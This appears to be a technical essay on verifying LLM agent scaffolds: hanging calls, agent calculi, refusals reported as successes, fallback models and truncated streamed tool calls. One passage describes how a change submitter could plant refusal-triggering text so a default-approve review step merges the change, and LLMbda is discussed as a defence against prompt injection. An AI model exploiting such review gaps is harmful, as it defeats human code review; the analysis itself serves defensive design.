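If `Div(q)` is true, the first part of the rule is false, so `wp(r := call(q), Q, X)` is false for every Q and X. This holds even if both postconditions are `true`, because the program still has to end. An error handler does not help, since it only changes what X requires. If a program is certain to reach a call that may hang, no total-correctness claim about it is provable. A timer can remove the divergence, but the model has to include the timer and the code that runs when it fires.

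Partial correctness can still be proved when a call may hang, because it uses the weakest liberal precondition, `wlp`, which has the same rules without `not Div(q)`. A scaffold whose handler closes the task after every exception satisfies "if the program ends, the task is closed", whether or not the call can hang. If the call hangs, the task stays open, but the program never reaches a final state that could violate the postcondition. The proof therefore doesn't establish the operator's second property, that every task is eventually closed.

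A partial-correctness proof can also miss harm done before a program hangs. Suppose a scaffold runs a tool on truncated output, the tool deletes a file, and the scaffold then calls the model again for a summary, but this second call always hangs. A postcondition that forbids tools from running on unfinished output still holds for this program, because the program never reaches its end.

The specification should therefore check safety properties at the point of action, for example with an assertion directly before the tool:

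```
assert response is Complete
run(tool_call)
```

The `assert` rule, which is the same in `wlp`, requires the condition to hold in every run that reaches this line, including runs that hang later. If a scaffold never checks the stop reason, the verifier now finds a counterexample whenever `Ret(q)` includes a `Truncated` outcome containing a parseable tool call.

Other formalisms also treat divergence as a distinct behaviour. JML has a `diverges` clause for the conditions under which a method may fail to return. CSP, a notation for communicating processes that Tony Hoare introduced in 1978, has a failures-divergences model. In that model, a failure is a sequence of events together with a set of events that the process may then refuse to take part in. (This is unrelated to a language model refusing a request.) A divergence is a sequence of events after which the process may take internal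 steps forever and never interact again. The model allows a process any behaviour after a divergence, so nothing useful can be proved about it from then on. Likewise, under total correctness, nothing useful can be proved about a scaffold whose call may hang.

CSP distinguishes a server that computes forever from one in deadlock, which is stuck waiting and refuses every event. A scaffold cannot distinguish the two, because the connection is silent either way. In the model of a call, "divergence" therefore covers both, as well as a connection that the network dropped without notice.

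### λ_A: a model call as a function from string to string

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, presents a small typed programming language for describing agents. Its proofs comprise 42 theorems in 1,519 lines for the proof assistant Coq, with no steps left unproved. The language has 11 constructs, and four of them matter here:

- `lam p θ` is a call to a language model with the prompt `p` and the parameters `θ`.
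- `tool[f]` is a call to an external function `f`.
- `guard e P` runs `e` and tests whether its result satisfies `P`.
- `fix_n e` is a loop with the body `e` and a limit of `n`, which represents the usual agent loop with a maximum number of steps.

Liu gives every model call the type `Str → Str`, a function from strings to strings. Liu studies the case in which the model's temperature is zero and each input yields one string, and assumes that external functions are total, meaning that they return a value for every input. Under these assumptions, `Ret(q)` in the rule for calls contains a single string, `Exc(q)` is empty and `Div(q)` is false.

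By the type-safety theorem, evaluating any well-typed agent either produces a value of the expected type or ends in a guard failure, which is a well-defined error. This rules out mistakes such as feeding a tool's output into a component that expects a different type. The theorem rests on two lemmas: progress, which means that a well-typed program that is not yet a value can take another step unless a guard has failed, and preservation, which means that each step keeps the type. The proof of progress directly uses the assumption that a model call always has an answer, so the call can always take its next step.

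A deployed agent's call can also end in a way the theorem does not cover. If the API returns a 529, the client library raises an exception, which is neither a value of type `Str` nor a guard failure. A guard cannot catch it, because `guard e P` applies its test to the result of `e`, and there is no result. Liu acknowledges this gap in a remark on threats to validity, noting that Coq treats model and tool calls as total functions, which "may not hold for real APIs (timeouts, rate limits)."

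The termination theorem states that `fix_n e` ends after at most *n* unfoldings if every model call and tool call ends. An unfolding is one run of the loop body, which receives a copy of the loop with its limit reduced by one. So an agent with a limit of 20 steps stops after at most 20 iterations, even if the model never ends the loop itself. This is useful in practice because Liu's checking tool found that 88 of 835 agent configurations from GitHub had neither a stopping tool nor any other mechanism that would end the loop.

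The theorem limits how often the loop runs, but not how long an iteration takes. If an agent's first call hangs, the agent waits forever but stays within the bound of 20 iterations. The condition that every call ends is exactly `not Div(q)`. If the API can stop responding, the operator has to establish that condition by other means before the theorem applies.

The bound of *n* unfoldings also depends on the loop body. Liu's proof assumes that the body calls the loop again at most once per unfolding. The usual agent loop does this, but the typing rule does not require it. A body that calls the loop twice in succession has the right type and unfolds up to 2^*n* − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times with a limit of 20. The loop still terminates, so the error affects only the bound.

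In the paper's overview, a loop with a limit of zero gets stuck, but the formal evaluation rule returns the loop's current input as its result. Under that rule, an agent that runs out of steps returns its unfinished state as a value of the same type as a finished answer. The calling program therefore cannot tell the two apart by type, even though Liu distinguishes a clean termination from a "forced truncation".

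Liu also ran 133 tests against a real API, and all passed. Each test compared an output with the expected one, so the tests support the semantics of calls that return but are not evidence about calls that fail.

The calculus could represent more outcomes with its existing variant types, whose values carry one of several labels, and its `case` construct, which has a branch for each label. If model calls had the type `Str → Outcome`, every agent would have to branch on the outcome before using the output, and the type checker could reject an agent that omitted a case. The type-safety theorem would then cover API errors that a wrapper has converted to values. Exceptions that escape the wrapper would still need their own rules, and the termination theorem would still depend on every call ending.

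### The LLMbda calculus: errors as text

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) addresses a different problem, attacks in which text from an untrusted source steers an agent. It adds operations on conversations to the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language of functions. The operator `@` sends a value to the model as a prompt and parses the reply. In the paper's interpreter, `@` returns `[true, value]` if the reply parses and `[false, message]` if it does not. A program can therefore tell malformed output from usable output, a distinction that Liu's type for model calls does not make.

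The calculus has no separate outcome for a failed API call. The revised version of July 2026 includes an interpreter written in the proof assistant Lean, and the interpreter's network code returns "the response text (or an error string)." A failed call therefore looks like a reply from the model. The program continues at the next line after an error, which avoids the missing edge of the open-task example. But treating the error as a reply merges `Failed` with `Complete`, and the difference matters to the programs that Garby and colleagues wrote in the calculus.

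Their agent RANDORI asks the model for code in a loop. If the reply does not parse, the loop sends the parser's message back with an instruction to return only a valid expression. When the API is down, the loop gets an error string that also fails to parse, so the agent responds to the outage by telling the model to correct its syntax. After six unsuccessful calls the loop returns `null`, which the next line of the agent tries to apply as a function.

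Another of their functions, `quarantine`, uses a separate model conversation to extract information from untrusted text. It makes up to four attempts and produces a success flag and a result, but returns only the result. After a failure, a plan that asked for an account number would therefore receive an error message instead, with no flag to mark it as an error. If the error text parsed as a value, even the discarded flag would be `true`. A separate `Failed` case would let both functions respond to an outage without guessing from the text.

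The main theorem of the calculus is less affected by these problems. It is a noninterference theorem, which guarantees that data with a restricted label cannot influence results that an observer without access to that label can see. The theorem is termination-insensitive, meaning it does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a run ends. Like partial correctness, it therefore still holds when calls hang.

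The semantics relates a program to its final result, so it cannot distinguish a crash from a hang, since neither produces a result. The first version, from February 2026, defined a failed assertion as a program that loops forever. This is harmless for noninterference, but an operator who wants a record for every task needs the distinction, because a handler can run after a crash but not after a hang.

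The revised calculus assigns a probability to each possible reply from the model. The probabilities of a program's results may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the program fails with an error or never ends. A theorem equates these probabilities with those of the interpreter's results, under the stronger assumption that the probabilities of the model's replies add up to one. Every call must therefore return a string. Error strings can satisfy this condition if the distribution includes them, but a call that hangs violates it.

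The theorem also assumes that replies are independent, given the conversation so far. An outage breaks that assumption, because an overloaded service is likely to fail several calls in a row. A proof under demonic choice doesn't need the assumption, because it covers every sequence of outcomes, including 20 consecutive failures.

Garby and colleagues regard the lack of error recovery as a considerable weakness of RANDORI. They suggest making error handling part of the language, or moving to a total language, which has no runtime errors. A total language would prevent errors in the program itself, such as applying `null` to an argument. It would still need an outcome type for its calls, because calls to an overloaded API would still fail.

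### How finely to divide the outcomes

The six cases and divergence are a starting point. Adding cases makes the formal model more work to check, but having too few can hide faults. Two outcomes can share a case only if the scaffold does the same thing after both, and both satisfy the property or both violate it.

Breaking this rule causes either false alarms or missed faults. Suppose a scaffold records refusals as declined and errors as failed, but its model merges `Refused` and `Failed` into one case. If the merged case can lead to either branch, the verifier will examine a run in which the scaffold records a refusal as failed. The real program cannot do this, so the verifier raises a false alarm, which wastes time. If the merged case always leads to the error branch, the verifier never examines the refusal branch, so the proof is worthless for that branch and a fault there goes unnoticed.

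How an outcome reaches the scaffold also matters. A library may return a truncated response or raise an exception for it, and different code runs in each case, even though both outcomes have the same name. The model can treat them as one case only if a handler routes both to the same code.

The operator's two properties allow a fairly coarse division of outcomes. If the scaffold catches every exception, has a timer for silence, and records a task as failed after anything other than a complete response or a refusal, three cases are enough: complete, refused and everything else. These match the three closing records. The output has to stay in the model because a complete response may or may not contain a tool call. If a developer later lets the scaffold continue paused turns, `Paused` needs its own case again, as does `Failed` if the scaffold starts to retry errors.

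How the outcomes are divided greatly affects how long a tool takes to explore every sequence of them. If each of 20 calls can have seven outcomes, there are 7^20 paths, or about 8 × 10^16. With three outcomes, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 × 10^9. A tool that checked a million paths per second would finish the smaller set in about an hour and the larger one in about 2,500 years. These figures assume that the program continues after every outcome, as it can when a timer ends a hanging call with an error. If a hanging call ends the run instead, the seven outcomes give about 4.4 × 10^15 paths, which would still take about 140 years.

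An inductive invariant avoids both enumerations. It is a condition that holds before the first call and that every round of the loop preserves, whatever the outcome. For a scaffold that handles 20 tasks in turn, a suitable invariant is that no earlier task is open when a new one begins. This holds at the start because there are no earlier tasks. For the inductive step, the verifier assumes that the invariant holds at the start of some round and checks, for each outcome, that the scaffold closes the current task before it begins the next. Including the check for the start, the proof requires eight checks for seven outcomes, or four for three outcomes, and it covers any number of tasks.

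With an invariant, merging outcomes saves only four checks, so there is little reason to risk a wrong merge. Coarse cases are more useful for a bounded search or a test suite, where each additional outcome multiplies the number of paths. But someone has to find the invariant, and a condition that is true but too weak to prove that it still holds after the next round will fail its check even though the program is correct.

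The way the formulas are written also affects how much computation verification takes. The rule for a call repeats the postcondition for every outcome, so if a tool applies it to 20 calls in a row without simplifying, the copies multiply with each call, as paths do in a search. The tool can instead name the condition at each program point and use that name in every outcome, which keeps the formula's size roughly proportional to the program's length. The two versions are logically equivalent, but Leino points out that an automatic prover can handle some equivalent forms of a verification condition much better than others. If a prover times out on a model with seven outcomes, it may therefore need a better encoding rather than fewer outcomes.

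## Refusals that arrive as successful responses

The formal model has a separate case for refusals, `Refused`, which helps only if the scaffold can tell a refusal from an answer. That depends on where the refusal came from and how the provider reports it.

### Three forms of refusal

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals generated by the model itself arrive as standard text responses, so the scaffold receives a normal message with a normal stop reason. He (2026) reported on Microsoft's support forum in April that a GPT-5.4 deployment had begun to reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", even to "hi", although nobody had changed the code or the system prompt.

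No program can reliably detect a refusal written as ordinary text. A search for "I'm sorry, but I cannot" misses refusals worded differently and flags a correct answer if the task was to write a letter turning down an invitation. Such a refusal is therefore a `Complete` outcome in the formal model.

OpenAI can mark a refusal separately from ordinary text, using a `refusal` field on the message in its Chat Completions API and an item of type `refusal` within the message in the newer Responses API. A scaffold can detect either with one comparison. OpenAI describes the field in its guide to Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model's text follow a developer's schema, because a refusal may not fit the schema. A scaffold that asks for free text should still expect refusals in ordinary text.

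Code that finds a refusal has to stop processing the response. In the guide's samples for JSON output from the Responses API, the Go version does this by returning immediately. The Python version prints the refusal and then tests whether the status is `completed`, so a refusal with that status would also go through the branch for finished output.

The remaining form comes from a safety classifier, a separate system that can decline a request on the model's behalf. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows such a response: the HTTP status is 200, the stop reason is `refusal` and the list of content is empty. (If the classifier intervenes later, some output may come first.) A further object, `stop_details`, can contain one of five categories:

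- `cyber`, for requests that could enable cyber harm
- `bio`, for requests that could enable biological harm
- `frontier_llm`, for help with developing competing AI models
- `reasoning_extraction`, for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer
- `general_harms`, for other areas of the usage policy

Anthropic notes that benign work can trigger four of the five refusal categories, but gives no such warning for `reasoning_extraction`. The category can also be permanently null if a refusal fits none of the five. A handler that looks for a known category would miss those refusals, so it should test the stop reason instead, which works as long as the provider sets it correctly.

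Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how the API reports the model's own refusals. In June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) stated that these also have the stop reason `refusal`, but the later documentation puts them under ordinary text. A formal model that allows both is safe whichever document is right.

Scaffolds need a similar allowance on Bedrock, where the stop reason for a refusal seems to depend on the operation they use. AWS's list of stop reasons for streamed messages doesn't include `refusal`, but AWS also shows a refused request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's format, with empty content and `refusal` as the stop reason.

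### Why error rates don't show refusals

All three forms can arrive with a status of 200. A monitor that counts exceptions or statuses in the 500s records them as successes, so an agent can have every request refused and still show an error rate of zero.

Products built on the API can make refusals even harder to detect. In a batch job, Anthropic reports a refused item as `succeeded`. In its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, a result with the subtype `success` can still be a refusal, so Anthropic recommends checking the result's stop reason, which is taken from the last message. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, with the refusal recorded only in `stop_details`. Anthropic says `stop_details` can also be null on a refused turn. The documentation doesn't rule out a refused turn with both `end_turn` and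 a null `stop_details`, which would leave no sign of the refusal.

Some safety decisions do appear as errors. Anthropic returns a 400 when an input fails its validation or copyright checks. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which can arrive in the middle of a stream. This code can mean that OpenAI has blocked one request or temporarily revoked access to the model. These outcomes belong under `Failed`, and an error monitor will count them.

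An operator who wants to see the other refusals has to log them separately. The scaffold can emit an event when it detects a refusal with a mark or a stop reason, but if the refusal is in ordinary text, it can only count a consequence, such as tasks that ended without the expected tool call.

### A review step that approves by default

Suppose a scaffold uses a model to review each change to a program before merging it. The prompt includes an instruction to reply with "APPROVE", or with "REJECT" and a reason.

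```
r = call(model, review_request)
if "REJECT" not in text(r):
    merge(change)
```

The test works for both replies the developer expected. It also merges the change after any other reply that doesn't contain the word "REJECT", such as an apology or an empty string. Anthropic's sample handler would pass an empty string to this test after an empty reply with `end_turn`, because its default branch returns `""` when there is no text.

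The corrected test requires an explicit approval in a complete response:

```
r = call(model, review_request)
if r is Complete and text(r) == "APPROVE":
    merge(change)
else:
    hold(change)
```

| What the review call returns | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| "APPROVE" | merge | merge |
| "REJECT: deletes user data" | hold | hold |
| "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." | merge | hold |
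| Classifier refusal without content | merge | hold |
| Empty reply with `end_turn` | merge | hold |
| "This change is unsafe because", cut off at the token limit | merge | hold |
| "APPROVE", cut off before "once line 40 is gone" | merge | hold |

The last row shows why the outcome matters as well as the text. The comparison also has to match the whole reply, because the refusal "I can't answer with APPROVE" contains the word "APPROVE".

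A proof with an arbitrary string in place of the model's reply might not have found the fault. The verifier does consider empty replies and apologies, but if the specification is "never merge a change when the reply contains REJECT", the original code satisfies it for every string. The fault is in the specification, which forbids merging in that one case and leaves every other case open. If the specification is instead "merge only after a complete response that approves", written as an assertion directly before `merge`, the verifier can report the empty string as a counterexample.

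The original test is also a security vulnerability. Whoever submits a change partly controls what the reviewer reads, so they could get the change merged by including text that causes a refusal.

It is better for the reviewer to return its verdict in a tool call than in text. Anthropic advises using a tool call for any decision that a program would otherwise extract from text by matching a pattern. The reviewer would call a tool such as `submit_review` with its verdict as the argument, and the scaffold would merge the change only if the response was complete and contained exactly one such call, with the verdict "approve". The scaffold has to hold the change if there is no call, because a call can't be guaranteed: requests that force a tool call fail on Anthropic's newer models.

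OpenAI warns that under Structured Outputs the model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. If the schema offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer that receives an empty change might therefore approve it. A third value, such as "cannot review", lets the model report the problem instead.

OpenAI likewise recommends that agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions "fail closed when review is unavailable". The drawback is that held changes accumulate. If a team writes security patches, the `cyber` classifier may decline many harmless reviews, and somebody has to check those changes by hand. The corrected test also doesn't check the quality of a review, so the scaffold still merges a bad change if the model approves it in a complete response.

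### The tool loop in Anthropic's documentation

The usual agent loop has a similar default. Anthropic's page on stop reasons gives a short version of it, which amounts to this:

```
loop:
    response = call(model, messages, tools)
    if response.stop_reason == "tool_use":
        run the tools and add their results to messages
    else:
        return response      # labelled "Final response"
```

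This code runs tools only if the stop reason is `tool_use`, so it never runs one after a refusal. But its return value is a problem, because only two of the six stop reasons that end the loop, `end_turn` and `stop_sequence`, indicate a normal end.

A contract for the loop makes the gap visible. The strongest statement about the stop reason that a verifier can prove is:

```
ensures result.stop_reason != "tool_use"
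```

A caller that presents the result as an answer must also check that the stop reason is one of the two normal ones, that the response has content, and that the content is what the task called for, since a refusal in ordinary text passes the first two checks. The same page advises developers to "always check `stop_reason`" and provides a handler with a branch for refusals. A developer who copies only the loop, without this handler, will miss the refusals that the stop reason marks.

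Another sample on the page, `get_complete_response`, prevents the caller from making that check. It joins the text of up to three responses and returns only the text, without the stop reason. If a classifier declines the first request before any output, the function returns an empty string. In the review example, this would have caused the change to be merged.

A loop adds a problem that the five-line scaffold avoids by making only one tool call. The model may call tools in four rounds and the fifth may end in a refusal, after the agent has issued a refund but before it has sent the email explaining it. Recording the task only as "declined" would suggest that nothing happened, so the scaffold should also record which tools have already run.

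### Why a refusal is not a transient fault

A request that fails because of a rate limit or an overload may succeed a minute later, since those errors depend on how busy the service is. A refusal depends on what the request contains, which waiting doesn't change. Anthropic states that resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that, for the company's related checks, rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

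The refused content also stays in the conversation. Anthropic warns that a scaffold that continues without resetting the conversation will get further refusals. If a scaffold handles a queue of tasks in one long conversation, a refusal on the third task could lead to a refusal on the fourth, even if the fourth is harmless.

Retrying a refused request as if the refusal were a temporary fault can affect more than that one task. Anthropic counts every refused request against the organization's rate limits and bills refusals in three of the categories even if they produce no output. OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email if an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach its high-risk thresholds. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the organization's access to the model. A loop that keeps resending one flagged request could therefore stop every other task.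 A handler for refusals should normally record the task as declined and go on to the next.

Anthropic says that an identical request will usually meet the same refusal but doesn't promise it, so a proof in the formal model should not assume it. Modelling the outcome as a demonic choice allows for either result.

### Fallback models

A fallback model is a second model that answers when the requested one refuses or is unavailable. Anthropic's version, which was in beta in November 2026, covers only refusals. A scaffold opts in for each request by setting the `fallbacks` parameter to either a list of up to three models or `"default"`, which leaves the choice to Anthropic. If a safety classifier declines the request, the API runs it on the fallback model within the same call, and the scaffold receives one response. Rate-limit, overload and server errors from the requested model don't trigger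 the fallback and reach the scaffold as usual. With `"default"`, the refusal stands if Anthropic recommends no fallback for that category of refusal.

The response identifies the model that answered in three places:

- The top-level `model` field contains the name of the model that produced the returned message.
- A content block of type `fallback` marks each handover, with the names of both models and the category of the refusal.
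- The list `usage.iterations` has an entry for every attempt. An attempt by a fallback model has the type `fallback_message`.

In Anthropic's example, Claude Fable 5 declines a request in the `cyber` category and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The `model` field is `claude-opus-4-8` and the stop reason is `end_turn`, so a scaffold that reads only the text will not detect the change of model. A `fallback_message` entry doesn't guarantee an answer, because the fallback model may have declined too. If every model declines, the scaffold receives the last one's refusal.

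If the fallback model has reached its rate limit or is overloaded, the API doesn't try it and returns the preceding refusal. The `recommended_model` field in `stop_details` then gives a model that can be requested directly. A request that ends as `Complete` at a quiet time can therefore end as `Refused` at a busy one. A rise in refusals may come from a capacity problem on the fallback model, even though the scaffold never requested that model by name.

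A fallback can also affect later requests. After a conversation falls back, the API stores a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered. For about an hour, it sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model if they include `fallbacks`. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and describes it as best-effort, so the requested model may answer again at any turn. Because no model declines on a turn routed this way, the response has no `fallback` block, and a scaffold that looks only for that block will attribute the turn to the wrong model. The `model` field and `usage.iterations` still show which model answered.

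When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, its classifiers sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Developers had not asked for this fallback, though the request logs showed which model had responded. A model name can also be an alias. OpenAI notes that, for its cybersecurity models, the model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access.

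### What a proof may assume about the model's identity

Some claims about an agent depend on facts about one model. For example, an operator might have tested Claude Fable 5.1 on thousands of returns, found that it never requested a refund without an order number, and used this as an assumption in a proof. Once the request includes `fallbacks`, the assumption no longer covers the call, because another model may produce the response.

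Fallback models are also hard to test. A fallback model receives the requests that a classifier declined, so its results on ordinary tasks may poorly predict how it handles them. It may also take over in the middle of a conversation that another model began. The API drops Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning because the permitted fallback models can't read it. In a streamed response, the fallback model can continue text that the first model started.

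The set of possible models is not fixed either. For Fable 5, UK AISI gives Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback, while Anthropic's *Fallback credit* also lists Opus 5. In the default mode, Anthropic chooses the fallback and does not publish its choice for each model. An operator who needs a fixed set can name the fallback models explicitly, up to four per call. The setting also applies to individual requests. Bricken and colleagues point out that when one of several agents in a session meets a refusal, only that agent moves to the fallback model, so an operator can't assume that the whole session runs on one model.

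A proof that assumes nothing about the model holds regardless of which model responds. *Containment Verification* and Shashank's agent proofs allow any proposal of the right type, whether it comes from Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8. The scaffold's parser still has to accept the new `fallback` content block. Code that expects text in the first block would fail on a response that opens with a `fallback` block, and that failure would reach the scaffold as an exception.

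An operator who does need a claim about particular models can leave `fallbacks` out of the request, or check the identity of the model at the point of action:

```
if r is Complete and r.model in Qualified:
    run(tool_call)
else:
    record(task, "closed: failed")
```

`Qualified` is the set of models for which the operator has established the assumption. The check has to read the `model` field of the finished response. If a streamed response changes models partway, the opening event contains the name of the requested model, and the change appears only in the `fallback` block and the final usage record. The proof therefore assumes that the provider reports the model correctly, and it should state this assumption.

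## Truncated output and streams acted on before they end

A streamed response can change models partway through. It can also be truncated, which means the output ends before the model has finished it. The formal model has a case for this, `Truncated`, but a scaffold that reads a stream can run a tool before the call has any outcome, and so act on output that later turns out to be unfinished.

### How output gets cut short

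The simplest cause is the request's `max_tokens` limit. Generation stops when a response reaches it, even in the middle of a tool call, and Anthropic documents responses whose last block is an incomplete call. Generation also stops when the input and output together fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Anthropic gives each cause its own stop reason. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an OpenAI response has the status `incomplete` and the reason `max_output_tokens` in both cases, so a handler can't use the reason to determine whether a higher limit would help.

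Many models also reason before they answer, and the hidden reasoning counts towards the same limit. OpenAI says this takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 for reasoning and output at first. If reasoning uses up the limit, the customer pays for a response with no visible text.

*Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives some counts for the model `gpt-5.2-codex`. The user sent a question about a web vulnerability five times at each setting and counted the blank responses:

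| Reasoning effort | Limit of 350 tokens | Limit of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| low | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| medium | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| high | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Given a one-sentence request to run some unit tests, the model at high effort returned five blank responses out of five, even with a limit of 800 tokens. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the same request with the same limit can succeed once and fail the next time. The blank responses contained reasoning items but no message, so a scaffold that reads only the output text gets an empty string.

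Whether the scaffold receives partial text can depend on how it made the request. *GPT-5 on "minimal"*, another forum post, reports that a GPT-5 call without streaming returned nothing if the limit cut its answer short, and that OpenAI billed all 400 tokens as reasoning. A reply in the thread about blank responses describes the same fault. A `Truncated` outcome must therefore allow for no output even when the model had begun its answer.

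A scaffold can also hit a limit that its developers didn't know about. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a team moving a chat application to OpenAI's newer API found that some streams produced reasoning events but no text. These streams always used exactly 2,048 output tokens, so the team concluded that a default limit applied. Sometimes the stream ended with `response.completed`, as if it had succeeded, and sometimes the connection dropped. A proof therefore has to cover truncation even if the scaffold sets no limit.

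The other causes lie outside the model. One is an error event after a 200 status, where Anthropic warns that the usual error handling doesn't apply. A connection can also close without a final event. In *Outbound streams to api.anthropic.com dropping mid-response since Jul 5*, duende1313 reported that Anthropic's API accepted every call from one service on the hosting platform Railway, but the connection closed before each response was complete. Redeploying the service, moving it to another region and switching to streaming made no difference. The post doesn't establish whose network or software was at fault.

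In that case the client library raised an exception. A library that treats the end of the data as the end of the response would instead return a truncated answer, and the scaffold would have to detect that the final event was missing.

### A streamed tool call, event by event

Suppose the model calls a tool named `delete` to remove the directory `/srv/app/cache`. The table below shows the resulting stream in Anthropic's event format, without `ping` events, which can appear anywhere and have no content.

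| Event | What the scaffold has received | What it doesn't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| `message_start` | an empty message with a null stop reason | whether any output will follow |
| `content_block_start` | the name `delete` and the placeholder `{}` | the arguments |
| `content_block_delta` | `{"path": "/srv` | the rest of the path |
| `content_block_delta` | `{"path": "/srv/app/cache"}` | whether the block will close |
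| `content_block_stop` | a closed block | whether more blocks will follow, and why generation will end |
| `message_delta` | the stop reason, here `tool_use` | whether the stream will end properly |
| `message_stop` | the end of the message | nothing about this response |

In Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, the scaffold assembles a tool call's arguments by starting with an empty string, appending each fragment, and parsing the result when the block closes. If the tool takes no arguments, the placeholder input is identical to the finished input, so the scaffold can't tell whether the call is complete until a later event arrives.

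A closing event means only that a block will get no more fragments, so a closed block may still be incomplete. Anthropic explains that if a safety classifier declines the request partway through a block and a fallback model takes over, the API closes the open block itself. A block cut off by the token limit, however, may never close. Debian's *test_beta_messages.py*, a copy of a test file from version 0.76.0 of Anthropic's Python SDK, includes a sample response that the limit cut off inside a tool call. Its events go straight from the last fragment to the stop reason, without a closing event for the block.

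### The commit point

The commit point is the event in a stream after which the scaffold may treat the output as final and act on it. For a tool call in Anthropic's format, the safe choice is `message_stop`, if the stop reason is `tool_use`.

The stop reason arrives in `message_delta`, slightly before `message_stop`, and a developer might want to commit there. Anthropic documents "one or more" `message_delta` events per stream, each of which can change top-level fields of the message. A proof about a scaffold that commits at the first stop reason therefore has to assume that no later event changes it and that no error follows. Waiting for `message_stop` avoids both assumptions and should usually add very little delay, since nothing else has to be generated. However, if the connection breaks between the two events, the scaffold throws away a response that was probably complete.

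A scaffold that uses an SDK may not receive the final event. In the tests that Debian archives, all three lists of expected events end with `message_delta`, yet the helper `get_final_message` returns a message each time. Either the sample streams lack `message_stop` or the SDK doesn't pass it on. Either way, a returned message doesn't show that the final event arrived. The scaffold can still require a stop reason of `tool_use`, and the proof should then state the remaining assumption about the SDK.

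The closest equivalent in OpenAI's Responses API is `response.completed`. Truncated responses have reportedly arrived as completed ones, so this event is a weaker commit point unless OpenAI has since fixed the fault. A scaffold can add its own checks, such as requiring at least one message or tool call in the output.

When a scaffold can safely act on streamed text depends on what it does with the text. A chat program can show text as it arrives, because it can later add a notice that the response is incomplete, as Anthropic recommends for truncated answers. A scaffold that emails the text to a customer, or searches it for a verdict, has to wait for the final event, as it would for a tool call. It also has to check that the response ended normally, because a truncated response can still have a regular final event.

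Without streaming, the scaffold receives the whole response at once and can't act too early, but it still has to check the stop reason. Anthropic's API streams the input of a tool call as string fragments, but the final input is always an object. Without streaming, the scaffold therefore doesn't get the raw argument text and can't detect an incomplete call by looking for a missing brace.

### Prefixes that are valid but wrong

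A scaffold might do without a commit point if unfinished output always looked unfinished. Shell commands show why this fails. Suppose that the scaffold extracts commands from the model's text, and that the model is writing:

```
rm -r /srv/app/cache
```

If the output stops after `/srv/app`, the shell deletes the whole application, and if it stops after `/srv`, the shell deletes everything else in that directory too. Both truncated commands are valid. `DELETE FROM orders` is also a valid database statement, even if the model was about to add `WHERE status = 'test'`. In each case the missing text would have narrowed the action, so the truncated version deletes more than the complete one would.

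JSON objects are safer in this respect because an object isn't valid until its opening brace is closed. If the model puts the command in the arguments of a tool call, a scaffold with a strict parser rejects `{"command": "rm -r /srv` with an error.

A lenient parser removes this protection. Such parsers close open strings, lists and objects so that a program can show arguments while they are still arriving. Anthropic's Python SDK uses one to accumulate tool calls. Debian's *test_partial_json.py*, from version 0.75.0 of the SDK, tests this parser on an object that breaks off inside the string value of its last field. By default, the parser silently drops the unfinished field. If the request includes the beta header for fine-grained streaming, the parser keeps the field with its partial string. Only text that could never become valid JSON, such as a word without quotation marks, raises an error.

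These rules give the following results for two delete calls. In the second call, the optional argument `only` restricts the deletion to matching file names.

| Text received before the cut | Strict parser | SDK, default | SDK, with the beta header |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"command": "rm -r /srv` | error | `{}` | `{"command": "rm -r /srv"}` |
| `{"path": "/srv/app", "only": "*.tm` | error | `{"path": "/srv/app"}` | `{"path": "/srv/app", "only": "*.tm"}` |

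Neither lenient mode is safe. Keeping the half-written string makes the first call delete a parent directory. Dropping the unfinished field makes the second call delete every file in the application, and that call would still pass a check against the tool's schema because `only` is optional.

Truncated lists cause the same difficulty. In the truncated response from the SDK's tests, the model had begun to write a tax guide to a file called `taxes.txt` when it reached the limit, after 124 output tokens. The final message contains a well-formed call to the tool `make_file`, with two arguments of the right type: the file name and a list of four lines (a title, a blank line, the heading "INTRODUCTION" and another blank line). Anthropic's developers wrote the test to expect this object, so the behaviour is intended. A scaffold that ran the call would write a four-line file, and if a complete guide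 already existed under that name, the fragment would probably replace it. Only the stop reason, `max_tokens`, shows that the output was cut off.

### Streaming without validation

By default, Anthropic's API waits until the model has finished each argument of a tool call, checks that the argument is valid JSON, and then sends it. If a developer sets `eager_input_streaming` to true for a tool, the API sends the text as the model writes it, without this check. The string that a scaffold assembles from the fragments may then be invalid JSON even if the stream ends normally.

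Arguments can still arrive truncated under the default, because the API sends a finished value in several pieces and the connection can break between them.

A verifier who wants to rely on the default also has to check the request headers, because an older beta header turns on unvalidated streaming for every tool that leaves the field unset. Only an explicit `false` overrides the header, which may be set in a shared client configuration, far from the tool's definition.

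When a tool call's arguments don't parse, Anthropic recommends returning the raw string to the model as an error result, without running the tool, so that the model can correct the call. This satisfies the rule against running tools on unfinished output. When a response reaches the token limit partway through an argument, Anthropic suggests either asking again with a higher limit, which has its own consequences for a proof, or repairing the partial input. Repair is reasonable if the scaffold only displays the result, but with a tool that has lasting effects, it produces the calls in the table above.

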